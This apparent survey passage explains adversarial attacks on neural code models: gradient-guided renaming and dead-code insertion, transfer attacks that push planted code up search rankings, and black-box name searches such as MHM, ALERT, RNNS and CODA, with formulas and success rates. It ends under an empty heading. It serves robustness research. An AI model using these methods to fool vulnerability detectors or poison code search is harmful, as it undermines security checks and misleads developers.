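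|---|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec | Renaming | Any wrong answer | 94.0% | 65.9% |
| code2vec | Unused variable | Any wrong answer | 78.2% | 45.1% |
| GGNN | Renaming | Any wrong answer | 42.0% | 3.8% |
| GGNN | Renaming | Chosen answer | 31.0% | 2.2% |
| GNN-FiLM | Renaming | Any wrong answer | 16.5% | 4.4% |
| GNN-FiLM | Renaming | Chosen answer | 12.4% | 3.8% |

Random names fool code2vec two times out of three, so the model's fragility explains much of the gradient attack's 94% success rate. The gradient matters more for GGNN, where random changes to a name's characters almost never work. Yefet and colleagues suspect that adding an unused variable is less effective than renaming an existing one because it affects only a small part of the code.

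DAMP's often-quoted targeted success rate of 89% is for the label "mergeFrom", its best result among ten target labels. The other nine range from 17% for "clear" to 52% for "init", and the average of all ten is 39%. A much simpler method uses counts from the training data to pick the variable name most strongly associated with the target label. It reached 91% on "mergeFrom" and beat DAMP on four of the ten labels, although its average was only 28%. An attacker with the training data but no access to the model could therefore achieve a good part of DAMP's success rate.

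DAMP differentiates with respect to one-hot vectors, but it can also attack models that look up embeddings by row number, as most current models do. Any such lookup can be rewritten as a one-hot vector times the embedding table without changing the model's output. DAMP also worked on GGNN and GNN-FiLM, which build the vector for a name from its characters, by using a one-hot vector for each character. DAMP needs access to gradients and a fixed list of symbols to choose from.

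### Programs with holes

*Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues, 2020) combines this method with other kinds of edits. The attack rewrites the code but leaves a name or string blank, then uses the gradient to choose what goes there. For example, it can wrap a method in a `try`/`catch` statement and choose the name of the caught exception, or add a print statement and choose the text to be printed.

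The attack tries sequences of k rewrites. For each, it puts a placeholder token in the hole, computes the gradient for the placeholder and fills in the highest-scoring token. If the placeholder occurs more than once, the attack averages the gradients. For a single hole, this ranks the tokens in the same order as summing the gradients. The attack keeps the program with the highest loss.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested two models that predict a method's name word by word. Seq2seq reads the program as a sequence of tokens, while code2seq reads paths through the syntax tree. They measured performance with the F1 score, which is 100 when the predicted name has all the right words and no others. Before the attack, seq2seq scored 37.8 and code2seq scored 41.4 on one Java dataset. The table shows how many points some of the rewrites lowered F1 by when the tool filled the hole at random or with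 the gradient.

| Rewrite | seq2seq, random | seq2seq, gradient | code2seq, random | code2seq, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrap in `try`/`catch` | 2.5 | 9.4 | 1.4 | 7.8 |
| Add a print statement | 2.7 | 6.1 | 3.8 | 10.2 |
| Rename a local variable | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Unroll a `while` loop once | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Loop unrolling leaves no hole for the gradient to fill, so the gradient cannot improve it. Inserting code did more damage here than renaming a local variable, the opposite of what DAMP found on code2vec. One likely reason is that the tool chose the variable at random, and many variables have little influence on the prediction.

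When the attack could pick the most damaging of eight rewrites for each program, the F1 score of seq2seq fell from 37.8 to 23.3 with gradient-chosen tokens and to 29.5 with random ones. With five rewrites in a row, it fell to 11.5 with gradient-chosen tokens and 18.8 with random ones. Eight rewrites can form 8⁵ = 32,768 sequences of five, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues tried only ten random sequences per program. They note that one rewrite with gradient-chosen tokens is often stronger than five with random tokens. For the normally trained models, this was true in four of the eight combinations of model and dataset.

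### Choosing where to make the change

The gradient can also help to decide which part of the program to alter. Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs Using Optimized Obfuscations*, treat this as a problem of its own. They call every place where an edit is possible a site. Their example is a short function:

```
def foo():
    b = 0
    r = b + 5
```

It has five sites, namely the two variables and three places for a print statement. A vector z has a 1 for each site that the attack changes and a 0 for the others. For each site i, a one-hot vector uᵢ picks the new token. If P is the original program, written as a series of one-hot vectors, the altered program is

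P′ = (1 − z) · P + z · u.

The token from u replaces the original token where z is 1, and the original stays where z is 0. The attacker may change at most k sites. A variable that occurs twice should count as one site and get the same new name in both places. In the example, renaming `b` to `world` and adding `print("set")` at the end changes the prediction to "delete".

Trying every combination is impractical, because even choosing two of the five sites and a token for each from a vocabulary of 15,000 gives 10 × 15,000² = 2.25 billion programs. Srikant and colleagues therefore relax the problem by letting z and u take fractional values between 0 and 1. If z is 0.7 for `b`, and u for that site is 0.6 `world` and 0.4 `set`, the model receives a mixture of 30% `b`, 42% `world` and 28% `set`. No real program contains such a mixture, but the network can process it, and the loss now has useful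 slopes for both z and u.

The attack searches by projected gradient descent, which takes a step along the gradient and then moves the result to the nearest point that satisfies the constraints. For example, if only one site may change, the values for all sites can add up to at most 1. If a step gives two sites the values 0.9 and 0.5, which add up to 1.4, subtracting 0.2 from each gives the nearest allowed point, 0.7 and 0.3. Finally, the attack treats these fractions as probabilities and draws a real program from them.

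Updating the choice of sites (z) and the tokens (u) together tended to get stuck at poor solutions. Alternating optimisation improves the choice of sites with the tokens held fixed, then improves the tokens with the sites held fixed. Each round takes twice as much computation, but the search reached its best result in three rounds instead of about ten.

The loss is also jagged, so its slope at one point may be a poor guide to its values nearby. Randomised smoothing replaces the loss at a point with its average over random points nearby. Srikant and colleagues averaged over ten points and, to save time, varied only u. The table gives their success rates on Python functions.

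| Method | At most 1 site | At most 5 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Random sites and tokens | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ramakrishnan and colleagues' attack | 19.87% | 37.50% |
| Joint optimisation | 23.32% | 41.95% |
| Alternating optimisation | 23.16% | 43.53% |
| Joint, with smoothing | 23.95% | 48.70% |
| Alternating, with smoothing | 30.25% | 51.68% |

When the attack can change only one site in the program, the best method's success rate is about one and a half times that of the earlier attack. Choosing the site accounts for only about three percentage points of that gain, and smoothing adds another seven. Allowing more sites soon yields smaller gains, and the success rate is about 60% with 20 sites.

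These percentages are not comparable with DAMP's 94%, because they count words in the predicted names instead of programs. If the correct name is "set item" and the attack changes only "item", that counts as one success out of two.

Srikant and colleagues' comparison with the earlier attack may also overstate the advantage of their own. They say the earlier attack chooses its edits at random and uses the gradient only for the tokens, but the algorithm that Ramakrishnan and colleagues published tries all eight rewrites and keeps the most damaging one. The results for random changes are also hard to reconcile. On the same collection of Python code, Ramakrishnan and colleagues' random attack lowered the F1 score of the same type of model from 34.3 to 29.3. Some difference is to be expected, because that attack could keep the most damaging of eight rewrites and included programs that the model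 already got partly wrong. Even so, it is surprising that Srikant and colleagues found no measurable effect from up to five random edits to each of 2,800 programs.

### CARROT

CARROT is an attack that renames identifiers and inserts dead code, guided by gradients and changes in the model's predictions. According to Tian and colleagues, it uses hill climbing, repeatedly making the change that looks best from the current program. Such a search can stop too early, for instance when two new names would fool the model together but neither helps on its own.

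Tian and colleagues extended CARROT from C and C++ to Java and Python and ran it on their fifteen victim models. They compared it with ALERT, a renaming attack that uses no gradients.

| Victim models (average over five tasks) | CARROT | ALERT |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 42.9% | 38.5% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 38.9% | 46.7% |
| CodeT5 | 33.9% | 41.0% |

Success rates differed widely between tasks. CARROT succeeded in 84.3% of cases against CodeT5 on vulnerability prediction but in only 3.5% against GraphCodeBERT on clone detection. It had no consistent lead, even though it could use gradients and insert dead code. Tian and colleagues think that ALERT usually did better because it searched more thoroughly. ALERT made more calls to the model and took 375 hours for all the experiments, compared with 291 for CARROT. A longer search can therefore make up for not having gradients, but the comparison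 doesn't show that gradients are useless.

### What the gradient cannot supply

A rewrite such as replacing a `for` loop with a `while` loop has no intermediate steps, so it has no gradient. An attacker can still apply each possible rewrite and check whether the model gives the desired label, but without a gradient to guide which one to try. Yefet and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that changes such as swapping statements do not allow targeted attacks. Srikant and colleagues use a relaxation that eases the lack of gradients a little. Whether to insert a print statement is a yes-or-no choice, but they can represent it as a fraction because they mark the possible places in advance.

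Even renaming is harder to attack when a model splits names into several tokens. A one-hot gradient compares one token with another, which is enough for code2vec, whose vocabulary holds whole names, but CodeBERT splits `index2dict` into three tokens. An attack can replace each of these tokens with another, but it then misses every name with more or fewer tokens. HotFlip treats an inserted character as a change to every later character in the word, since each moves one place to the right. In a program, an extra token moves everything after it, and an estimate that adds up hundreds of such changes would be very rough. The model may also split the new name differently from the tokens the search chose. If the search picks `in` and `dex`, the resulting name is `index`, which the model may read as a single token. The attacker then has to run the model on the finished text to learn the real effect.

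Attackers often can't access a model's gradients in any case. *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training* (2025) objects to white-box attacks because companies offer closed models such as ChatGPT through an interface that gives no access to weights or gradients.

### Borrowing gradients from another model

A transfer-based attack avoids this problem by taking its gradients from a public model. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerable Code Search*, used such an attack on code search, in which a model turns a query and each piece of code into vectors and ranks the code by similarity to the query. Their attack renames identifiers in an unrelated piece of code to make it rank highly for a chosen query. It adds up the gradients over all occurrences of an identifier, as in the example with `total`, and favors tokens that resemble a word in the query.

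Wang and colleagues computed the changes on CodeT5+, a small public model. The similarity between query and code rose by an average of 38.9 points (where a similarity of 1 is 100 points) on CodeT5+ itself, 39.3 on Nomic-embed-code, a model about 60 times larger, and 27.1 on Voyage-code-3, which is closed. It rose for about 99% of the 10,000 pairs on all three models. Yefet and colleagues reported a lack of transfer, but the two results may be compatible, because raising a similarity score by any amount is easier than changing a predicted label.

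The effect on search depends heavily on the set-up. Wang and colleagues measured it with the mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 if the correct code always comes first and 50 if it always comes second. When they altered a tenth of the irrelevant code to match each query, Voyage-code-3's score fell from 87.1 to 9.5. In a more realistic test, 20 queries shared a collection of 500 pieces of code, and only one altered piece targeted each query. Nomic-embed-code's score fell from 81.2 to 66.8, but the correct code was in the top five as often as before.

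They also ran an adapted version of DAMP on OASIS, another search model, using OASIS's own gradients. On 1,000 pairs, DAMP raised the similarity by 10.5 points, while the changes computed on CodeT5+ raised it by 18.7. DAMP had no extra credit for query words, so this doesn't show that borrowed gradients are better than a model's own. The query words contributed more than the gradient did. Without them, the gain on Nomic-embed-code dropped from 39.3 to 22.7 points. Without the gradient, it dropped only to 35.4, so an attacker who just chose names that resemble the query would have kept 90% of the effect.

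## How are replacement names found using only a model's outputs?

A black-box attacker finds replacement names by trial and error. They rename a variable, send the altered program to the model and measure how far the model's confidence in the correct answer drops. Each query tests only one program, whereas a gradient can rank a whole vocabulary in one computation. The published attacks differ mainly in how they choose which names to test.

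### The size of the search

If a function has five local variables and each has 50,000 possible names, renaming them can produce about 50,000⁵, or 3 × 10²³, altered programs (slightly fewer, since two variables can't share a name). Trying them all at 1,000 queries per second would take about ten trillion years.

Suppose the attacker narrows the choice to 30 new names per variable and also lets each variable keep its old name. This leaves 31⁵ combinations, or about 28.6 million, which would take eight hours to test at the same speed. That is still far too many queries for a single function if the model's owner charges for them or limits them. An attacker who settles on a name for one variable before moving to the next needs at most 5 × 30 = 150 queries, but may miss names that only work together.

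### Accepting or rejecting random names

An early attack, MHM (Metropolis-Hastings Modifier), samples names from the full list and uses the model's confidence to decide which ones to keep. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*, borrowed the method from statistics. In each round, MHM picks one of the program's identifiers at random, picks a random new name that the program doesn't already define, and queries the model. Write p(x) for the model's confidence in the correct answer for the current program x, and x′ for the program with the new name. MHM then accepts the new name with probability

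α = min{1, (1 − p(x′)) ÷ (1 − p(x))}.

If the new name lowers the confidence from 0.90 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.20 ÷ 0.10 = 2, so MHM always accepts it. If the name raises the confidence from 0.80 to 0.90, the ratio is 0.5, and MHM accepts it half the time. Accepting some names that raise the confidence lets the search continue when no single replacement would lower it.

The formula is a special case of the general Metropolis-Hastings rule,

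α = min{1, π(x′)Q(x|x′) ÷ (π(x)Q(x′|x))},

where π is the distribution that the sampler should follow and Q is the chance of proposing a given step. MHM sets π proportional to 1 − p(x), so that it favours programs the model gets wrong. Because it picks identifiers and names uniformly, a renaming and its reversal are about equally likely, and the two Q terms cancel.

This rule guides the search only weakly. In the long run, MHM visits a program with a confidence of 0.10 nine times as often as one with a confidence of 0.90. Suppose one program in 1,000 has a confidence of 0.10 and all the others have 0.90. MHM would then spend 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 999 × 0.1), or about 0.9%, of its rounds on the program that fools the model. This is much better than the 0.1% from blind guessing, but MHM would still need over 100 rounds per success.

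MHM nevertheless worked well on the models of its time. The models classified programs by which of 104 programming problems they solved. MHM fooled an LSTM, an older type of network that reads tokens in order, on 71.3% of 1,000 programs. It fooled ASTNN, which reads syntax trees, on 92.1%, although ASTNN was more accurate (98.2% against 92.9%). One successful attack renamed `sushu`, romanized Chinese for "prime number", to `maxindex`. The original name was a strong clue to the problem, and renaming variables easily reduces accuracy that depends on such clues.

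Zhang and colleagues also tried an attack designed for sentences, which swaps words using a genetic algorithm. It fooled the LSTM 92.5% of the time, but only 11.1% of the resulting programs were valid code, which cut its success rate to 10.3%. It could not attack ASTNN, because ASTNN has to parse the code first. All of MHM's programs compiled and gave the same results as the originals on the test cases.

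### A short list of plausible names

ALERT, the renaming attack by Yang and colleagues, asks a language model for suggestions instead of sampling from a long list. CodeBERT learned to fill in hidden tokens during its training, so it can propose names that suit the surrounding code. For one occurrence of `index2dict`, ALERT works as follows:

1. It splits the name into the subword tokens `index`, `2` and `dict`.
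2. For each token, the language model ranks the tokens that could stand in its place.
3. ALERT combines these into 60 candidate names and puts each one into the program. The language model turns the new tokens into vectors that depend on the surrounding code.
4. It compares these vectors with those of the original name and keeps the 30 closest candidates.

ALERT measures closeness by cosine similarity, a·b ÷ (‖a‖‖b‖), which depends on the directions of two vectors but not their lengths. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are at right angles and have a similarity of 0. ALERT needs this step because a name can fit the context and still mean something quite different from the original.

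ALERT repeats the procedure for every occurrence of a variable, combines the lists, and removes duplicates, keywords and illegal names. A variable that occurs often can therefore have more than 30 candidates.

BERT-Attack finds replacement words for sentences in much the same way, but a poor replacement can reverse a sentence's meaning and make the attack invalid. A badly chosen local name in a program only looks odd, as long as it doesn't clash with another name. ALERT restricts its names so that people will accept them, and developers rated them as more natural than MHM's.

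The suggested names come from the same pre-trained model that the victim model is built on. A strict black-box attacker might not know which model that is, but could guess, since CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT are public.

### Which variable to change first

ALERT next estimates how much the model relies on each variable. It replaces one occurrence with a token that stands for an unknown word and measures how far the confidence drops. The importance of a variable is the sum of the drops over all its occurrences:

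importance = Σᵢ (p(x) − p(x with occurrence i masked)).

Suppose the model's confidence is 0.90 and a variable occurs three times. Masking each occurrence separately lowers the confidence to 0.80, 0.85 and 0.88, so the drops are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02, and the variable's importance is their sum, 0.17. A variable that occurs once and causes a drop of 0.12 ranks lower, even though that drop is larger than any of the other three. Summing the drops makes sense for code because a new name has to replace every occurrence. Methods for text usually score each word separately.

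The score serves a similar purpose to the summed gradients in a white-box attack, but it shows only where a change is likely to have an effect, not which new name to use. It is also an estimate, because masking all three occurrences at once might lower the confidence by more or less than 0.17.

### Greedy search and its blind spot

ALERT starts with the most important variable and tries every candidate name for it. If one fools the model, the attack stops. Otherwise, it keeps the name that lowered the model's confidence most and moves to the next variable. This greedy search takes the best immediate step and never revisits earlier choices, a weakness that shows up even with two variables, `a` and `b`. The table gives a model's confidence in the correct one of two labels, so a value below 0.50 means a wrong prediction.

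| | `b` keeps its name | `b` becomes `y` |
|---|---|---|
| `a` keeps its name | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| `a` becomes `x` | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| `a` becomes `z` | 0.80 | 0.40 |

If the search starts with `a`, it chooses `x`, because 0.70 is lower than 0.80. It then renames `b` to `y`, reaches 0.60 and stops. It never tries `z` and `y` together, which would fool the model.

When greedy search fails, ALERT uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps several partial solutions and combines them. Each solution is a list of renamings. The algorithm starts with one solution per variable, which renames only that variable, using the best name that greedy search found for it. In the example, the starting solutions are "`a` becomes `x`" and "`b` becomes `y`".

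The algorithm then produces 64 new solutions per round. It makes each one by crossover with a probability of 0.7, joining the first part of one list to the rest of another. Otherwise, it uses mutation, which gives a randomly chosen variable a random candidate name. Here, a mutation that adds "`a` becomes `z`" to "`b` becomes `y`" would succeed. After each round, the algorithm keeps only the solutions with the lowest confidence. It runs five rounds per variable, with a minimum of ten rounds in total. For five variables, the genetic algorithm can make up to 25 × 64 = 1,600 queries, compared with about 150 for greedy search with 30 candidates per variable.

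Yang and colleagues compared ALERT with a version of MHM limited to ALERT's candidate names. They stopped MHM after 100 rounds because over 95% of its successes in a small trial came before then. The table gives the success rates.

| Victim model | Task | MHM | Greedy search alone | Full ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | Vulnerability prediction | 35.66% | 49.42% | 53.62% |
| CodeBERT | Clone detection | 20.05% | 23.20% | 27.79% |
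| CodeBERT | Authorship attribution | 19.27% | 30.28% | 35.78% |
| GraphCodeBERT | Vulnerability prediction | 55.17% | 71.98% | 76.95% |
| GraphCodeBERT | Clone detection | 3.42% | 6.75% | 7.96% |
| GraphCodeBERT | Authorship attribution | 32.11% | 46.79% | 61.47% |

ALERT's greedy search alone made 82.57% fewer queries than MHM, while the full attack, which adds a genetic algorithm, made 49.62% fewer. Adding the genetic algorithm almost tripled ALERT's queries and raised its average success rate by 4.8 points on CodeBERT and 6.6 on GraphCodeBERT. Most of ALERT's lead over MHM comes from the greedy search.

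The attack success rates for vulnerability prediction are high partly because the models under attack were weak. Both were right only about 64% of the time on a two-way classification task, so they probably favored the right answer only slightly in many cases, and a small change to the input could reverse the prediction. The authorship figures are also rather uncertain because the test set contains just 132 programs.

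### Searching among similar names

ALERT's short list saves queries but excludes most of the names that might work. *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) introduces RNNS, an attack designed to use a much longer list without testing every name on it. RNNS collects the variable names in a dataset of real programs and turns each into a vector, using a model separate from the victim. It then uses the results of past queries to choose which region of this vector space to search next.

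For each variable, the attack keeps track of the best name so far and the one it replaced. If E(name) is the vector for a name, the latest step is

Δe = E(current best) − E(previous best).

RNNS blends this step with earlier ones and moves a little further in the resulting direction:

Δs ← (1 − α)Δs + αΔe, with α = 0.2,

seed = E(current best) + Δs.

This α is a fixed blending rate, unrelated to MHM's acceptance probability. Suppose the vectors have two numbers each, the previous best name is at (1, 0), the current best is at (2, 1), and Δs starts at zero. The latest step is (1, 1), so Δs becomes 0.2 × (1, 1) = (0.2, 0.2) and the seed is (2, 1) + (0.2, 0.2) = (2.2, 1.2). If a name at (3, 1) is better still, the next step is (1, 0), Δs becomes 0.8 × (0.2, 0.2) + 0.2 × (1, 0) = (0.36, 0.16), and the seed moves to (3.36, 1.16).

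The seed may not match any real name exactly, so RNNS takes the 60 nearest names whose cosine similarity to the original name is above 0.85 and whose length differs from the original's by less than four. It queries the victim model with all 60, updates the best name and computes a new seed, repeating this for up to six rounds per variable. This lets the attack search a continuous space without gradients while testing only real names. The search helps only if names with similar vectors tend to have similar effects on the victim model, which the attack cannot guarantee.

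RNNS also ranks variables differently from ALERT, which masks each name and measures how much the prediction changes without it. RNNS instead gives each variable 16 fixed trial names in turn and measures how much the model's probabilities vary. For example, confidences of 0.90, 0.50 and 0.70 for one variable have a variance of 0.027, while 0.91, 0.89 and 0.90 for another have a variance of less than 0.0001, so the attack would start with the first variable. This measure is more relevant to an attack because it shows how much the choice of replacement matters.

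Zhang, Ma and colleagues tested the attack on CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5, each fine-tuned for six tasks. In the table, "problem classification" means functionality classification. Each entry averages the results for the three models, with the average number of queries per program in brackets.

| Task | ALERT | MHM | RNNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | 22.8% (1,994) | 29.3% (844) | 42.5% (895) |
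| Vulnerability prediction | 67.7% (807) | 70.7% (582) | 80.1% (446) |
| Authorship attribution | 52.9% (996) | 69.1% (708) | 75.2% (899) |
| Problem classification, Java | 49.8% (1,058) | 50.2% (1,005) | 70.4% (906) |
| Problem classification, Python | 54.3% (623) | 49.3% (988) | 72.8% (636) |
| Problem classification, C | 51.3% (645) | 47.4% (615) | 68.1% (623) |

RNNS had the highest success rate on all 18 victim models and needed the fewest queries on eight of them. Over all 18, it succeeded 68% of the time with 734 queries per program, compared with 50% and 1,021 for ALERT. Its successful attacks changed between three and four variables on average, while ALERT's changed about six.

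Removing the limits on similarity and length raised the success rate on every victim, by between 2 and 18 points. The largest gain was in authorship attribution with CodeBERT, from 73.39% to 91.74%.

The same experiments also show why search methods for text work less well on code. One such method, particle swarm optimisation, moves a group of candidate solutions towards the best ones found so far. With the same names to choose from, it succeeded less often than RNNS on all three tasks and used four to seven times as many queries. On Java problem classification, its success rate was 47.3% with 5,076 queries, compared with 75.1% and 816 for RNNS. A word in a sentence has only a few synonyms, which this kind of search can cover reasonably well, but a local variable can have thousands of legal names. The results also suggest that the longer list of names alone does not explain the success of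 RNNS.

RNNS is much weaker when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. With 66 possible authors, it made CodeBERT predict the chosen author in only 6.4% of cases. RNNS also never revisits an earlier choice, so it can get stuck like greedy search.

### Using failed attempts

A greedy search keeps only the best name it finds for each variable. If it tries 30 names, the other 29 results have no further influence. ITGen, the attack introduced in *Iterative Generation of Adversarial Example for Deep Code Models* (Huang, Sun and Yan, 2025), uses those discarded results to decide what to try next. It represents each altered program as a bit vector, a row of zeros and ones. For example, with five variables and 30 candidates each, 150 bits would be enough to record which new names a program contains. Programs that share most of their names then have similar vectors.

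ITGen feeds the vectors and the results of past queries into Bayesian optimisation. This method fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to predict the outcome for programs that the attacker hasn't tried. It generally favours programs with good predicted outcomes but also tries some whose predictions are very uncertain. Unlike a greedy search that has settled on `x`, the attack can return to `z` in another combination of names after `z` did poorly in one.

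Across nine victim models, ITGen improved the average success rate by 47.98% over ALERT and by 69.70% over another attack, BeamAttack. These figures could be relative gains or percentage points. If ALERT succeeded 40% of the time, for instance, ITGen would succeed about 59% of the time with a relative gain and about 88% with a gain in percentage points.

Another approach accepts a slightly lower success rate to save queries. In *Cost-effective adversarial attacks against Code LLM with model attention*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that their method, ADVSEL, cut queries by 35% to 43% and running time by about 21%, while the success rate fell by 0.62% to 0.70%. ADVSEL uses attention, the weights that determine how strongly a model links one token to another. These weights are internal to the model, so an attacker who sees only outputs would have to take them from a different model.

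### Which part of an attack matters most

Each new attack changes several things at once. RNNS, for example, has more candidate names than ALERT, a different ranking rule and a different search, so comparing whole attacks can't show which change helped. In *Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model*, Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore split the attacks into components and recombined them. They used CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 on four tasks: authorship attribution, clone detection, vulnerability prediction and problem classification. In one example, renaming `count` to `nil` in a Java program made a model assign the program to the wrong problem.

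The comparison covers three sources of names. The first generates random strings such as `IXSfZ`. The second is ALERT's method, which keeps the 30 suggestions whose tokens are most similar to the original name. The third takes up to 500 suggestions from CodeBERT and keeps the 90 that change the vector of the whole program least. The table shows the average success rates for five of the searches. Beam search is a greedy search that keeps the best two programs at each step instead of one.

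| Search | Random strings | Similar tokens (ALERT) | Similar program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.7% | 45.1% | 51.0% |
| Beam | 47.1% | 46.1% | 52.3% |
| Genetic | 53.2% | 49.3% | 53.5% |
| MHM | 45.6% | 38.0% | 37.2% |
| CodeAttack | 23.6% | 46.0% | 50.4% |

With greedy search, random strings succeeded as often on average as ALERT's names and used a quarter of the queries, although developers recognised nearly all of them as abnormal. Clone detection was the exception, where random strings succeeded 3.7% of the time, compared with 15.2% for ALERT's names. They also did badly with CodeAttack's search, probably because that search rejects changes that make the code too different from the original.

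Keeping names that barely change the whole program's vector raised the success rate of greedy search by almost six points. But this method supplies three times as many names as ALERT's, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from better names rather than more of them. On clone detection, its names did worse than ALERT's with every search method.

The order in which an attack renames the variables matters least. Wen and colleagues tested five ranking rules with beam search. With ALERT's replacement names, the average success rate was 45.9% for a random order, 46.1% for ALERT's masking, and 47.4% for a rule that tries replacement names and updates the ranking after every change. That last rule needed almost four times as many queries as masking. The small differences in success rate make sense because the search eventually reaches every variable unless it succeeds first. A good order mainly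 helps it succeed sooner, and masking needed about 14% fewer queries than a random order.

The choice of search has a larger effect. A genetic algorithm alone beat greedy search by four points with ALERT's names, but it used about six times as many queries. The benchmark counts queries on a different scale from the RNNS tests, so only the ratios are useful. MHM was the worst search in two of the three columns.

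The best combination used the program-based names with both a genetic algorithm and the RNNS ranking rule followed by greedy search. Its largest gain over ALERT was 22.57 percentage points on authorship attribution, where its success rate was 74.64%, compared with 52.07% for ALERT. Giving ALERT the new names raised its rate to 63.44%, about half of the gain, and the new pair of searches added the rest. Averaged over all four tasks, the combination's success rate was 61.4%, compared with 47.8% for ALERT. The names accounted for 5.6 points of that difference and the searches for 8.0.

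The benefit from the searches may have little to do with RNNS. The benchmark used only RNNS's ranking of variables, not its search among name vectors. Greedy search with this ranking was, on its own, less than one point better than ordinary greedy search. Replacing it with beam search in the winning combination lowered the average by less than one point.

A more likely reason is that ALERT starts its genetic algorithm from the results of its greedy search, while the new combinations run two searches independently. The attack succeeds if either search finds an adversarial example, so the combined rate can't be lower than the better of the two. ALERT's average was slightly lower than that of a genetic algorithm alone. Starting from the results of a failed search seems to hurt the genetic algorithm, and ordinary greedy search might have done just as well as the RNNS version if it had also run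 separately.

Results from different papers also suggest that the choice of names has a large effect. MHM succeeded against CodeBERT on authorship attribution 19.27% of the time when it had to use ALERT's names. In the RNNS experiments, where it drew 1,500 words from a fixed dictionary, it succeeded 64.70% of the time, compared with 34.98% for ALERT. The two teams trained their victim models separately, so part of the difference may have other causes. But much of ALERT's original lead over MHM seems to depend on restricting both attacks to names that people would accept. The benchmark did not cover CODA's approach of borrowing names from other programs.

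### What the attacker needs from the model

Nearly all of these searches depend on confidence scores. If a model returned only labels, the outputs with confidences of 0.90, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.88 in the masking example would be identical. Every variable would then have an importance of zero, and greedy search could not rank failed candidates. MHM could not compute its acceptance probability, and RNNS would have no basis for moving its seed. Rounding scores to one decimal place also loses information, since 0.90 and 0.88 both become 0.9.

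An attacker who sees only labels can still try names at random. In the benchmark, random search fooled the models 26% of the time on average, compared with 45% for greedy search using ALERT's names. Random search's success rate ranged from about 2% on clone detection to 34% on vulnerability prediction and 36% on authorship attribution.

The number of queries can also reveal an attack. Several hundred copies of a function that differ only in their variable names would look suspicious to anyone monitoring the service. This doesn't matter to a tester who runs the model on their own computer.

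Most of the victim models were small classifiers, fine-tuned to choose from a fixed set of labels. These attacks suit such models because they assign a probability to every label, so an attacker can see even a small drop in the correct label's probability. A model that answers in free text may not provide a comparable number. ITGen was also tested on models for generation tasks, but the detailed comparisons of ALERT, MHM and RNNS all come from classifiers.

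## How do differences between programs narrow the search?

An attacker can narrow the search by borrowing names and structures from programs that the model assigns to another class. If a model labels one program "sort" and another "palindrome", the labels must come from differences between the two texts. Some of these differences reflect what the programs do, which the attacker must preserve. The rest are differences in style, such as the kind of loop or the variable names, and the attacker can copy the palindrome program's style into the sorting program without changing its output.

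Tian, Chen and Jin (2023) built the attack CODA on this idea in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Models of Code via Code Difference Reduction*. Yefet and colleagues had already shown, with a baseline that used name counts, that training data can guide an attack. For each program it attacks, CODA selects a small set of other programs, called reference inputs, and copies their structures as well as their names.

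### From "sort" to "palindrome"

Tian and colleagues' example is a C function that sorts an array `a` of length `n`. The victim model labels it "sort" with a confidence of 96.52%. In outline, without the declarations, the function is:

```
void f1(int a[], int n) {
    for (i = 0; i < n; i++)
        for (j = 0; j < n - i - 1; j++)
            /* swap a[j] and a[j + 1] if out of order */
}
```

The reference input checks whether a number is a palindrome, which means that its digits read the same in both directions. It stores the digits in an array called `t`, has a parameter called `len` and uses `while` loops. CODA gives the sorting function the same kind of loop and the same two names:

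```
void f3(int t[], int len) {
    i = 0;
    while (i < len) {
        j = 0;
        while (j < len - i - 1) {
            /* swap t[j] and t[j + 1] if out of order */
            j++;
        }
        i++;
    }
}
```

The new function still sorts, but the model now labels it "palindrome" with 90.88% confidence. The name `len` suits the sorting function better than it suits the reference, where it holds the number being tested, not a length. The model has apparently learned to associate the name with palindromes anyway.

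In this example, `t` and `len` are the only names in the reference that the sorting function doesn't already use. The function has five variables, so there are 10 ways to rename one variable and 20 ways to rename two. Counting the original, this makes 31 versions. If each variable could take any of 50,000 names, there would be about 3 × 10²³. CARROT and ALERT both failed to find an adversarial example for this function.

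### Choosing the references

CODA first chooses a wrong class to aim for. It runs the victim model on the program and picks the class with the second-highest probability, on the assumption that the prediction will flip to that class more easily than to any other. If the model gives "sort" 0.80, "palindrome" 0.15 and every other class less, CODA collects training programs that are labelled "palindrome" and that the model classifies correctly.

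A class can contain thousands of programs, so CODA samples 256 of them and keeps the 64 most similar to the program under attack. To measure similarity, it replaces every identifier with the same placeholder, uses CodeBERT to turn each program into a vector, and computes the cosine similarity between the vectors. Without the placeholder, two programs with almost the same structure could look unrelated because their identifiers differ. This step compares structure, and CODA changes the names later.

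### Copying the structures

CODA has 20 rules for rewriting loops, branches, calculations and constants. For each rule, it counts how often the two forms occur in the references. If n_b is the count for the form before the rewrite and n_a the count for the form after it, CODA applies the rule to each occurrence in the program with probability

p = n_a ÷ (n_b + n_a).

Suppose the references contain 30 `while` loops and 10 `for` loops. CODA converts each `for` loop with probability 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75 and each `while` loop with probability 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25. Every loop therefore ends up as a `while` loop with probability 0.75, whatever its original form, so on average the program's mix of loops matches the mix in the references.

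Because the choices are random, CODA produces 64 rewritten versions and keeps the one with the highest average similarity to the references. It can pick that version with its own copy of CodeBERT, without sending all 64 to the victim model.

### Copying the names

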